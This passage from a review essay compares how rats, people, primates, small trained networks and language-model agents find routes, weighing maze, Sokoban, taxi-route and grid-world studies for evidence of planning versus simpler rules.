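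| Door locked, correct values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Back in A, the agent can either eat a meal worth 5 there or go on to B. It goes on, because according to its map that is still worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. It corrects the row for B only when it walks from B to C, and by then it has lost the smaller meal. A planner that stores single steps would trace the route from A, find the locked door and stay in A to eat.

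### Changed rewards and changed links in people

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this difference. Volunteers watched three-picture sequences, each ending in a reward, and learned which of two starting pictures led to the larger reward. For example, a face might lead through a bridge to a large reward, and a tree through a shoe to a small one. The researchers then showed only the middle and final pictures, after swapping either the rewards that followed the two final pictures or the final pictures that followed the two middle ones. Either change made the other starting picture the better choice. The volunteers then said which starting picture they preferred, without having seen either one since the change.

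A planner would adjust equally well to both changes. An agent with only a successor map would adjust to new rewards but not to new links. The 58 volunteers adjusted more to changed rewards than to changed links, but they still adjusted much more after links changed than in games where nothing changed. They also took longer to answer after links changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor map with planning.

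People might learn rewards more easily than links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner like this, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. Momennejad and colleagues' second experiment tested this possibility. Volunteers moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, the links stayed the same, but a large new reward appeared in a room they previously had no reason to enter. A successor map would undervalue the route to that room because their earlier trips had seldom led there. If people merely learned rewards faster, they should have done well, but they did about as poorly as when links changed. The odds of switching to the better first move were about 1.9 times as high after a simple change of rewards as after this one.

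The partial success with changed links doesn't prove that people planned when they answered. They could have mentally replayed old sequences beforehand and corrected the successor map that way. In the four-room example, imagining the walk from B to C once would correct the row for B.

### Blocked routes for people and rats

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, gave people a version of Tolman and Honzik's problem. Volunteers moved a marker across a 4-by-7 grid with invisible obstacles and penalties. After six blocks of practice, an extra wall closed the best route on about a third of the test trials, and they discovered it only when they reached it. In the first experiment, the shorter of the two remaining routes was worth 38.8 points on average and the longer one 48, so taking the shorter one was a mistake.

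Most people planned well. Fakhari and colleagues fitted 12 models to the trials without the extra wall and then used them to predict the detours, and a planning model predicted them best. In the first two experiments, however, the start and goal stayed the same throughout the test trials, so people could have learned, after a few trials with the wall, to go the long way whenever it appeared. The third experiment varied the start and goal, which makes this explanation less likely.

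De Cothi and colleagues tested 18 people and 9 rats on the same 25 maze layouts as their simulated agents. The rats ran for chocolate milk on a floor of 20 cm squares, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset. The goal stayed in the same unmarked place. The researchers removed squares to leave gaps and allowed 45 seconds per trial.

The researchers then calculated how probable each person's or rat's moves were under three learning algorithms. One stored only the value of each action, one planned, and one used a successor map. The successor map best explained 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. Success rates alone would have been misleading, because people's overall performance was closest to the planner's.

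By another measure, the distance between real and simulated paths, people were closer to the planner during the first five trials of each layout and closer to the successor map during the last five. They may have planned until they knew the layout and then relied on what they had stored. But the later trials also needed longer and more complex routes, so difficulty rather than experience could explain the shift.

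The comparison also depends on which algorithms the researchers included. None of the three followed the edge of the maze, although the rats spent more time there than the people did. The rats could also see much of the floor, while the simulated planner had to find the gaps by exploring. A planner given the same view might have matched the rats better.

### Capuchins and chimpanzees on computer mazes

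A computer can present hundreds of new mazes, which makes memorized routes much less useful. In 2003 Dorothy Fragaszy and colleagues reported that four chimpanzees and three capuchin monkeys had used a joystick to move a cursor through 192 mazes with one to five choices each. At some junctions the correct path first led away from the goal, or the wrong path ended close to it. The capuchins chose wrongly at 54 percent of these junctions and at 24 percent of the others. The chimpanzees' error rates were 13 and 14 percent, respectively.

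This difference may reflect experience rather than species, because the chimpanzees had already solved many computer mazes and the capuchins had not. Pan, Kennedy and colleagues (2011), in *Development of maze navigation by tufted capuchins (Cebus apella)*, gave three other capuchins the 192 mazes repeatedly for about three and a half years, until they stopped improving. When correct paths led away from the goal, these monkeys at first chose correctly only 26 to 44 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, as greedy ascent predicts. After practice, they scored 51, 81 and 85 percent.

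The final test included 24 new mazes, and each monkey did as well on these as on the familiar ones, so the monkeys hadn't merely memorized 192 routes. But the mazes required very little looking ahead. Every wrong path was a single straight dead end, so a monkey only had to look along a path and see whether it stopped. Pan and colleagues found little sign that the monkeys prepared a whole sequence of moves, since accuracy did not generally fall in mazes with more junctions or at junctions farther from the start. They concluded that the monkeys solved one junction at a time.

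Pan and colleagues also found an unintended clue. Correct paths led toward the middle of the screen more often than toward its edge (2,190 choices against 1,575), so a monkey that favored the middle would beat chance. The mazes would test planning better if correct paths led inward and outward equally often, and if the dead ends had junctions of their own, so that a monkey couldn't choose correctly just by glancing down the path.

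### The two-step task and its imitators

Many laboratories test for planning with a much smaller problem. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, in which a person makes a choice that leads to one of two second choices, and then may win money. In a simplified version, the left door leads to a red room 70 percent of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right door does the reverse. The chance of winning in each room changes over time.

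Trials with an unusual transition distinguish the two strategies. Suppose a person takes the left door, ends up in the blue room and wins. A learner that just repeats rewarded choices takes the left door again, but a planner switches to the right door because it usually leads to the blue room. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that fixed strategies can imitate the planner's pattern. An agent needs only four stored responses:

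| What happened last time | Next door |
|---|---|
| Won in the red room | Left |
| Lost in the red room | Right |
| Won in the blue room | Right |
| Lost in the blue room | Left |

This agent switches doors after an unusual transition and a win, as a planner would, but it doesn't predict where either door leads. The rule also works fairly well. If one room gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, for long stretches, the agent picks the better door on 80 percent of trials and wins on about 57 percent. Always taking the better door would win on 62 percent, and choosing at random would win on 50 percent.

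An agent can learn these four responses from reward alone if it gets enough practice. This is a more serious problem in experiments with animals, which often train for weeks, than in experiments with people who play for an hour.

Akam and colleagues also found that the usual analysis can mistake a learner that only repeats rewarded choices for one that plans. Suppose the red room often gives a reward and the learner already prefers the left door, which usually leads there. Most of its wins follow the usual transition to red, and many of its losses follow the unusual transition to blue. The learner tends to choose the left door again in both cases because it already preferred that door, but the analysis counts these repeated choices as evidence of planning. A better analysis has to account for what the learner preferred before each trial.

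An experimenter can expose the four stored responses by swapping the rooms that the doors usually lead to and telling the person about the swap. A planner changes doors at once, but a person relying on the stored responses goes through the worse door on 80 percent of trials until new ones are learned.

### Pausing at the choice point

Different calculations can lead to the same choice, so researchers have also studied what happens just before a rat chooses. Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look back and forth between the paths. In the 1930s Karl Muenzinger and Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, because they thought the rat was trying the options without walking down them. Rats do this less once a route is routine, and more while they are still learning or after conditions change, when planning would be most useful. But a rat with two competing habits might also hesitate.

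Choosing doesn't always take extra time. Seed and colleagues describe a model in which each option triggers its own response, and the animal makes the faster one without comparing the options. Suppose each response independently takes 1, 2 or 3 seconds with equal probability. The average is 2 seconds with one option but 1.56 with two, because the slower response never appears. Alex Kacelnik and colleagues found evidence for this model in starlings. A long pause at a junction therefore counts against this model, but it doesn't show what the animal is doing during the pause.

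The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from many of these cells while rats paused at a junction, and found that the cells for places ahead fired in order, along one path and then along the other. Two years later, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also fired at decision points, before the rat had reached any food. These findings are consistent with the rat imagining each path and judging its result.

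However, similar activity occurs when there is nothing to decide. In 2025 Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported that activity in the hippocampus and a neighboring region sweeps ahead of a moving rat, alternately left and right, many times a second. The sweeps extended to places the rat had never visited and could not reach. They may regularly scan the surroundings in a way that a planner could use, but they don't by themselves show that the rat is comparing routes. As with the model frog, the activity might accompany a choice that another part of the brain makes.

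An experimenter could disrupt the sweeps just while a rat pauses at the junction, on its first run after seeing a wall move. If the rat then chose badly in the changed maze but normally in the familiar one, the sweeps would probably be helping it to choose. But if the same disruption farther back along the path also impaired its choices, the rat might just be confused about where it is.

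## Small trained networks in mazes, box-pushing puzzles and street maps

An experimenter can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them while the network is making a choice, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. Researchers have used this access to look for planning in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and adjustable weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. In reinforcement learning, the network picks moves, and a training program adjusts the weights to make moves more likely if they earned more reward than expected. Researchers call the training model-free if the network has no built-in model of its surroundings.

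Such training doesn't require planning, but the choice of layouts can favor it. Stored moves can earn as much reward as planning if the maze never changes, but when every maze is new, the network has to use the walls in front of it, and it could use them to compute a field to climb. Many of these networks are convolutional, so they hold grids of numbers that match the maze, and each number depends on the nearby numbers in the previous layer. Suppose the target's number stays at 1, walls stay at 0, and in each round every other square takes 0.9 times the highest number among its neighbors. On the earlier grid with the pocket, 12 rounds would give the three squares that lead out from the start a value of 0.35 and the square at the back of the pocket 0.28, so an agent that climbs these numbers would leave the pocket at once.

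This would be spreading-field ascent inside the network. A network could also learn to plan by laying out several possible routes, checking them against the walls and picking one. Either method can solve mazes the network has never seen.

### Cheese in a new place

The best-known maze network learned to find cheese in the upper right corner and kept going there after the cheese had moved. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region near that corner, and these networks were more likely to go for the cheese when it was somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analyzed the inner workings of a network trained with the cheese always within the upper right 5-by-5 squares.

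In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, the network went to the cheese about 71 percent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even among mazes with the same number of steps to the cheese. An agent that compared only the lengths of open routes would not show this effect, but a direct pull toward visible cheese, as in greedy ascent, would produce it.

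Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels inside the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. While the network was solving one maze, the researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from a second maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

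A much smaller edit, raising a single number in one channel out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, also often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. It worked less well for places far from the path to the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the network's average probability per step of walking straight to each square. On 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Over a 10-step route, editing all 11 channels about doubled the chance of making every move correctly, from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. Moving the real cheese redirected the network better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

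### Which rule the maze network fits

A fixed route can't explain this, because the program generated a new maze each time. Greedily reducing the straight-line distance to the goal can't explain it alone, because the network would get stuck in the first dead end that pointed toward the goal. A network that followed a wall could reach the corner, but it would enter every dead end along that wall on the way.

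Spreading-field ascent inside the network probably fits best. One source of attraction would always be at the upper right, and the other would be at the cheese, with a pull that weakens with straight-line distance. This is only an inference from where the network goes. Mini and colleagues found where the network stores the cheese's location, but not how it uses that location to choose a route. A planner with two competing goals could make similar choices.

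The network had a new layout in every trial, but nobody gave it the unsensed-target test, because the picture it received always showed the whole maze, including the cheese. The version that Mini and colleagues studied would fail that test by design, because its internal numbers depend only on the present picture. If the cheese disappeared after the first move, the network would have no record of it. Editing a channel isn't a substitute for the test, because it changes what the network senses without requiring it to remember anything. The analysis also didn't separate out mazes where the route first leads away from the goal.

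Later work on this maze has mostly tried to change the goal that networks learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze with randomly placed blocks and uses a training method that favors mazes where the agent's reward is furthest below the best possible. A network that heads for the corner loses reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so even a few such mazes should have a large effect on its training. But even if a network always went to the cheese, that would not show whether it had planned its route.

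### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Take this row, with open floor above and below it:

```
T  .  A  B  .  #
```

Agent A has to get box B onto target T. If it steps right, it pushes the box against the wall and can never get behind it to push it back. The solution is to walk around to the far side of the box, which takes four moves, and then push left three times. The first move has to be up or down, which takes the agent farther from the target. A feedback rule that pushes the box toward the wall first can't correct the mistake later.

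In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area inside a wall. The most successful design had three convolutional layers with memory and ran through them three times before every move. Its reward was 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, minus a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its success fell by only 3.5 percent.

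Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. Their network passed the new-layout test, which checks the first of these. It also learned from little data much better than a smaller network of the same type. When both learned from only 10,000 levels, the large network solved 6.5 percent fewer new levels than training levels, and the small one 33.5 percent fewer. But neither result shows how the network found its solutions.

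### Extra computing steps before the first move

To test for the third sign of planning, Guez and colleagues forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level. The board didn't change, so the network got more time to compute but no new information. On levels of medium difficulty, its success rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure didn't improve.

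This is evidence against a network that looks up its answer in a single pass, because extra time would not help such a network. It is weaker evidence against an internal field, since a field also needs time to spread. In the pocket example above, an agent released after nine rounds has no slope to follow, and one released after ten does. The choice of levels may also have made the effect bigger. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller network had failed ten times with its memory wiped before every move, so the set is rich in levels that need computation spread over several moves.

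*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the test on a newly trained network and tracked the results through training. The benefit of extra computation steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those in its normal time. The trained network also often stands still for a few moves before acting, even though each of these moves reduces its reward, and its internal plan changes faster during these pauses. The pauses resemble those of rats at a junction, but here researchers could observe what was changing inside the network.

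### Reading and altering the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan with linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for a square of the board and predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

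Both probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's internal numbers contained information about its future moves that a simple formula could not get from the board alone. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate while the network stood still for five moves. In some levels, the arrows first formed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that was open. In others, walls appeared or disappeared during play, and the arrows changed to fit the new layout. Changing the walls during play is the new-layout test given halfway through a task, but Bush and colleagues present these levels as examples and report no success rate for them.

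A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as activity in the model frog accompanied a choice made elsewhere. To test whether the network used the plan, Bush and colleagues altered it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

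| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The arrows therefore guide the agent's behavior. The walking results are less striking than they look, because some random patterns also sent the agent the long way quite often. The third-layer pushing results are the clearest, at 81 percent against 4 percent.

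But the alteration doesn't distinguish planning from following the gradient of an internal field. Writing "never" on the squares of the short route works like a wall. A planner would go around it, and so would an agent whose field could no longer spread through those squares.

### How the plan grows, square by square

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of the same design builds its plan. They sorted its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold parts of a route. For example, in a channel for "push right", a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later go right. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous move, the network's success fell by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered success by 11 percent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels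 lowered success by 41 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network puts high numbers next to the boxes and the targets, and its weights copy each number to the next square along. This builds chains of pushes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a chain usually turns only when it can't continue straight. At a wall, the network produces a negative number that spreads back along the chain and erases it. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

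In one level, a chain growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight into a dead end. The negative number from the wall then erased the chain back to the fork, and a chain along the other branch completed the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the wall's negative number positive, the dead-end chain survived and the network tried to plan a push through the wall. Across 512 levels, they made the same change wherever a plan was collapsing next to a negative number. This prevented the collapse in 85 percent of cases in the channels for moves far ahead and 49 percent in the channels for moves coming soon.

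The same mechanism appeared in four more separately trained networks. The competition between directions was present after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training.

### Search or an internal field

Much of this resembles a field that spreads from the target. Numbers move one square at a time, walls block them, and the agent follows the local arrow. The network also tends to take whichever route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a box that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They first wrote most of each route into the network, leaving two squares to complete on each. The network took the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it took the shorter. It normally takes short routes because they are finished sooner, and it doesn't store their lengths, although every step reduces its reward.

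The plan also weakens with distance, as a scent does. On boards much larger than those in training, the chains end after 10 to 15 squares. The network solved a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the corridor on boards up to 25 by 25.

Other features of the network go beyond an ordinary field, which gives each place one best direction. The network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push a second box down from the same square. It holds the later push in a separate channel until the first is over. A field could represent this only if it had a value for every arrangement of the whole board. An empty 8-by-8 area with four boxes and an agent has about 38 million arrangements, but the internal state that Bush and colleagues probed contains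 about 6,000 numbers. The network also drops a route after extending it into a wall, whereas a scent is only blocked by it.

The Sokoban network represents sequences of pushes, predicts where each push would leave the box, and rejects sequences that end at a wall. It therefore counts as a planner under the definition used here. It is a crude one because it compares routes by whether and how strongly they connect, not by how many moves they would take. Taking the first route to connect doesn't disqualify it, since breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, also stops at the first complete route it finds.

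Taufeeque and colleagues don't explain everything the network does. The network sometimes switches between boxes partway through to save steps, and a small change to a wall can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Like the maze network, it always sees the whole board, so it never had to use information about a target it couldn't see.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride began with labels for the origin and destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "southwest", and the network learned to predict the next move. It received no reward and no observations of its surroundings,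 so it had to infer its position from the moves so far.

The researchers made three kinds of training data from real pickup and dropoff points: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. On new origin-destination pairs, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move that had the lowest predicted probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of rides that the networks completed validly.

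| Training rides | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

In the first row, the network's success fell by 33 points when each move had a 1 percent chance of being replaced. The training data imply that an average ride on a shortest route has about 38 moves, so about 32 percent of rides would contain at least one detour. A single detour was apparently enough to make nearly every affected ride fail. A planner with a correct map would recover by finding a new route from wherever it was.

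These detours moved the taxi off the routes the network knew, much like moving a rat to the next corridor. They are not quite the new-layout test, because the streets stayed the same. The network trained on random walks had seen far more ways of reaching each place, and it handled the detours far better.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the real map.

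### A good map and a compass

That conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal numbers and found a separate pattern for almost every intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these numbers at least nine times in ten. They also fitted a probe that predicted which intersection a given move would lead to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections left out of the fitting. When they made the network behave as if the taxi were at a different intersection, one move from its goal, it usually chose the right last move from there. In the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of intersections.

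The random-walk network makes errors partly because it loses track of the taxi's position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over and lead the network to choose a turn that doesn't exist. Long detours make this more likely because they take the taxi into situations that are rare in training. In the detour test, 32 percent of states were at least 40 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal, compared with 0.4 percent in ordinary rides.

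When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the network's success rate on detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. The change removed about a quarter of the failures, so either the correction was incomplete or the network also fails for other reasons.

Having a good map doesn't mean the network plans its routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that it chooses moves by combining two signals. One favors moves that are legal at the current intersection, and the other, called a goal compass, favors moves toward the destination. When they removed the goal compass, almost every move was still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 percent. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi went roughly that way.

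This is close to noisy ascent toward a remembered address, with the map used to avoid impossible turns. The network's routes also wander, as routes found by noisy ascent do. In one test they were 3.7 times as long as the shortest route, though changing one internal signal cut this to 1.26 times. This method works well in Manhattan, where the streets form a fairly regular grid and travelers rarely have to go far away from their destination to reach it. It should do worse on trips where one-way streets or the shape of the road network mean that every short route starts by leading away from the destination. Neither group reported results for those trips separately, so nobody has shown whether the network uses its knowledge of where streets lead to look further ahead.

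*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with deeper, narrower networks, some of which also learned to predict their own next internal state. Performance improved a lot with depth but little with width. Beckmann and colleagues compared two of these networks with the wide one that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. The narrow network with ordinary training completed 77.5 percent of the detour rides, the one that also predicted its next state completed 78.5 percent, and the wide network completed 63 percent. The extra training raised the probe's accuracy in reading street connections from the network's internal numbers from 82 to 95 percent, but its performance on detours barely improved.

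## Language-model agents in grid worlds

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and writes its next action as text. A program carries out the action and returns a new description, and the cycle repeats. The model has learned from many kinds of text, not just mazes, and it can write out its reasoning before it moves.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Before each move, the agent received the whole grid, with symbols marking walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, with six wall densities ranging from an open room to a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They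 compared its moves with the shortest routes, found with A*, and stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell as grid size increased, from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids, exchanging rows with columns, or swapping start and goal made no significant difference.

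The random grids serve as a new-layout test, which a fixed route would fail. The rotations and reflections also make it unlikely that the agent favors one direction. But greedy ascent doesn't favor a direction either, so rotating or reflecting the grids wouldn't change its average score.

### What simple rules would score

Arghal and colleagues did not test greedy or boundary-following agents on these grids, but some of the scores such agents would get are easy to calculate. In an open room, every step toward the goal is optimal, so greedy ascent would also score 100 percent.

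In a maze, an agent can score well on the percentage of optimal moves without ever reaching the goal. Each step changes the path distance to the goal by exactly one, up or down, because neighboring squares have opposite colors when the grid is colored like a checkerboard. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares therefore scores 50 percent. Suppose a greedy agent makes the first 8 moves of a 12-step route correctly, gets stuck, and steps back and forth until the limit of 18 moves. It never reaches the goal, but 13 of its 18 moves are optimal, and its score of 72 percent is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's average in the mazes without loops.

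To finish a 12-step route within 18 moves, an agent can make at most 3 wrong moves, because each one takes another move to undo. It therefore needs an accuracy of at least 83 percent. The average in those mazes was 66.6 percent, so some runs must have failed.

Given enough time, a boundary follower that always keeps to the wall would reach the goal in any maze without loops. It retraces its path out of each dead end, so every move in is wrong and every move out is optimal. A typical 15-by-15 maze without loops has 97 open squares joined by 96 links. If the goal is in a dead end, a right-handed and a left-handed follower together cross each link twice, making 192 moves. With a shortest route of 32 steps, 64 of those moves go deeper into dead ends and the other 128, or 67 percent, are optimal. The step limit would cut many of these walks short, which could raise or lower the score. Accuracy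 alone therefore can't establish whether GPT-OSS-20B, which has a similar figure, follows walls.

Some squares provide much better evidence about whether an agent plans. Where a step toward the goal is open but every shortest route starts by moving away, greedy ascent always chooses wrongly, so these squares work as a first-move-away test. At a crossroads where the correct move is straight ahead, left-handed and right-handed boundary followers both choose wrongly. Arghal and colleagues could score the agent at such squares using their existing runs.

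### Keys and doors

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and about 99 percent of its moves were optimal at each stage. Fetching a key can require first moving away from the goal, which an agent using greedy ascent toward the goal would not do.

Arghal and colleagues told the agent in the prompt to go to the key, then the door, then the goal, and before each move they told it whether it was carrying the key. A feedback rule could follow these instructions by heading for each object in turn, though walls might still trap it. A harder version of the test would sometimes include a second route to the goal that avoids the door and is shorter than the trip to the key. A planner would then ignore the key, while the feedback rule would still fetch it.

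The agent did less well at ignoring a key it didn't need. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. By the checkerboard argument, aimless moves would go toward the key about half the time, or more often if the key tended to lie away from the goal. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

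This looks like a habit triggered by seeing a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it told the agent to collect a key before opening a door, even when the grid had no door. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, or leaving doors out of the instructions, would help separate the two explanations.

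### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activations just before and just after its written reasoning. One probe reconstructed the grid, identifying about 75 percent of squares correctly before the reasoning and 60 percent after it. It placed the agent and goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

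The agent's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid 82.5 percent of the time and for the real grid about 87 percent. The model therefore seems to use information about the real grid that the reconstruction lacks. It can look back at the printed grid, so it doesn't have to store every wall at the few points in the text that the researchers probed.

A second probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves together. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here because routes often run straight. If an agent continues in the same direction 70 percent of the time, picking a direction at random and repeating it five times will be right about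 6 percent of the time. The probe's five-move result is therefore weak evidence of a stored plan.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's internal map would change its behavior, by copying in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activations in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers at once always did. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, editing the plan in a single layer often changed the route.

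Training may matter here too. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on grids. Models trained on random exploration formed a map-like representation, while those trained on shortest routes relied on the path taken so far, much as in the taxi networks.

### Grids that the agent sees only in part

When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking made the same mistakes, except that it didn't run into walls. Both models' written reasoning was mainly about the current position and included little about earlier moves. These were early trials, and Arghal and colleagues reported no success rates.

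Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) report better results on a similar task in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*. They tested nine models on a 19-by-21 grid in which each step revealed a 5-by-5 window. The models were given the goal's position at the start and had a limit of 400 steps. One layout had a single barrier, one had an S-shaped channel with dead-end bays, and one was a maze. The table gives the average number of steps for three of the models when the prompt included example moves.

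| Layout | Shortest route | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 26 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Channel with bays | 25 | 44 | 46 | Never arrived |
| Maze | 24 | 32 | 40 | 50 |

These three models reached the goal every time, except for GPT-5-mini in the channel, while random movement succeeded in 3 to 8 percent of runs. The prompt may partly explain the difference from the other study. Sandfuchs and colleagues showed only the current and previous maps, because longer histories had led to confusion and looping, while Arghal and colleagues included the whole conversation. The tested models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since been released.

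Sandfuchs and colleagues concluded that the models use heuristics rather than search, partly because their routes were longer than the shortest one. But the models had no full map, so the extra steps aren't evidence against planning. Success isn't strong evidence for planning either, because the models knew their own position and the goal's. With that information, the Bug1 navigation algorithm can reach the goal without planning in any such layout with an open route, though perhaps not within 400 steps.

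How the models moved is better evidence of heuristics. Many of the weaker ones drifted up and to the right and got stuck in corners, sometimes for more than 100 steps. GPT-5-mini failed every time in the channel but succeeded every time in the maze, which might happen if it followed a fixed rule that got it stuck in a particular bay. Sandfuchs and colleagues compared the models only with random movement and full-map routes. A fair test would add boundary followers and a planner such as D*, all with the same window.

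### Knowing the better move without making it

A model can fail to take a detour even when it has the information it needs to do so. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 5-by-5 grids where it saw only the four neighboring squares and a record of those it had seen before. It reached the goal within 24 steps on 54.6 percent of 1,400 grids. In 32.5 percent of runs, it got stuck alternating between the same two actions. Greedy ascent also does this behind a wall if it has to move at every step.

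But missing information doesn't fully explain the model's poor moves. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the path distance to the goal after each possible move, based on the squares seen so far. In 37.5 percent of tested situations, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in 0.1 percent. Another probe could read path distances across the whole grid, including squares where a wall forced a detour and made the city-block distance wrong.

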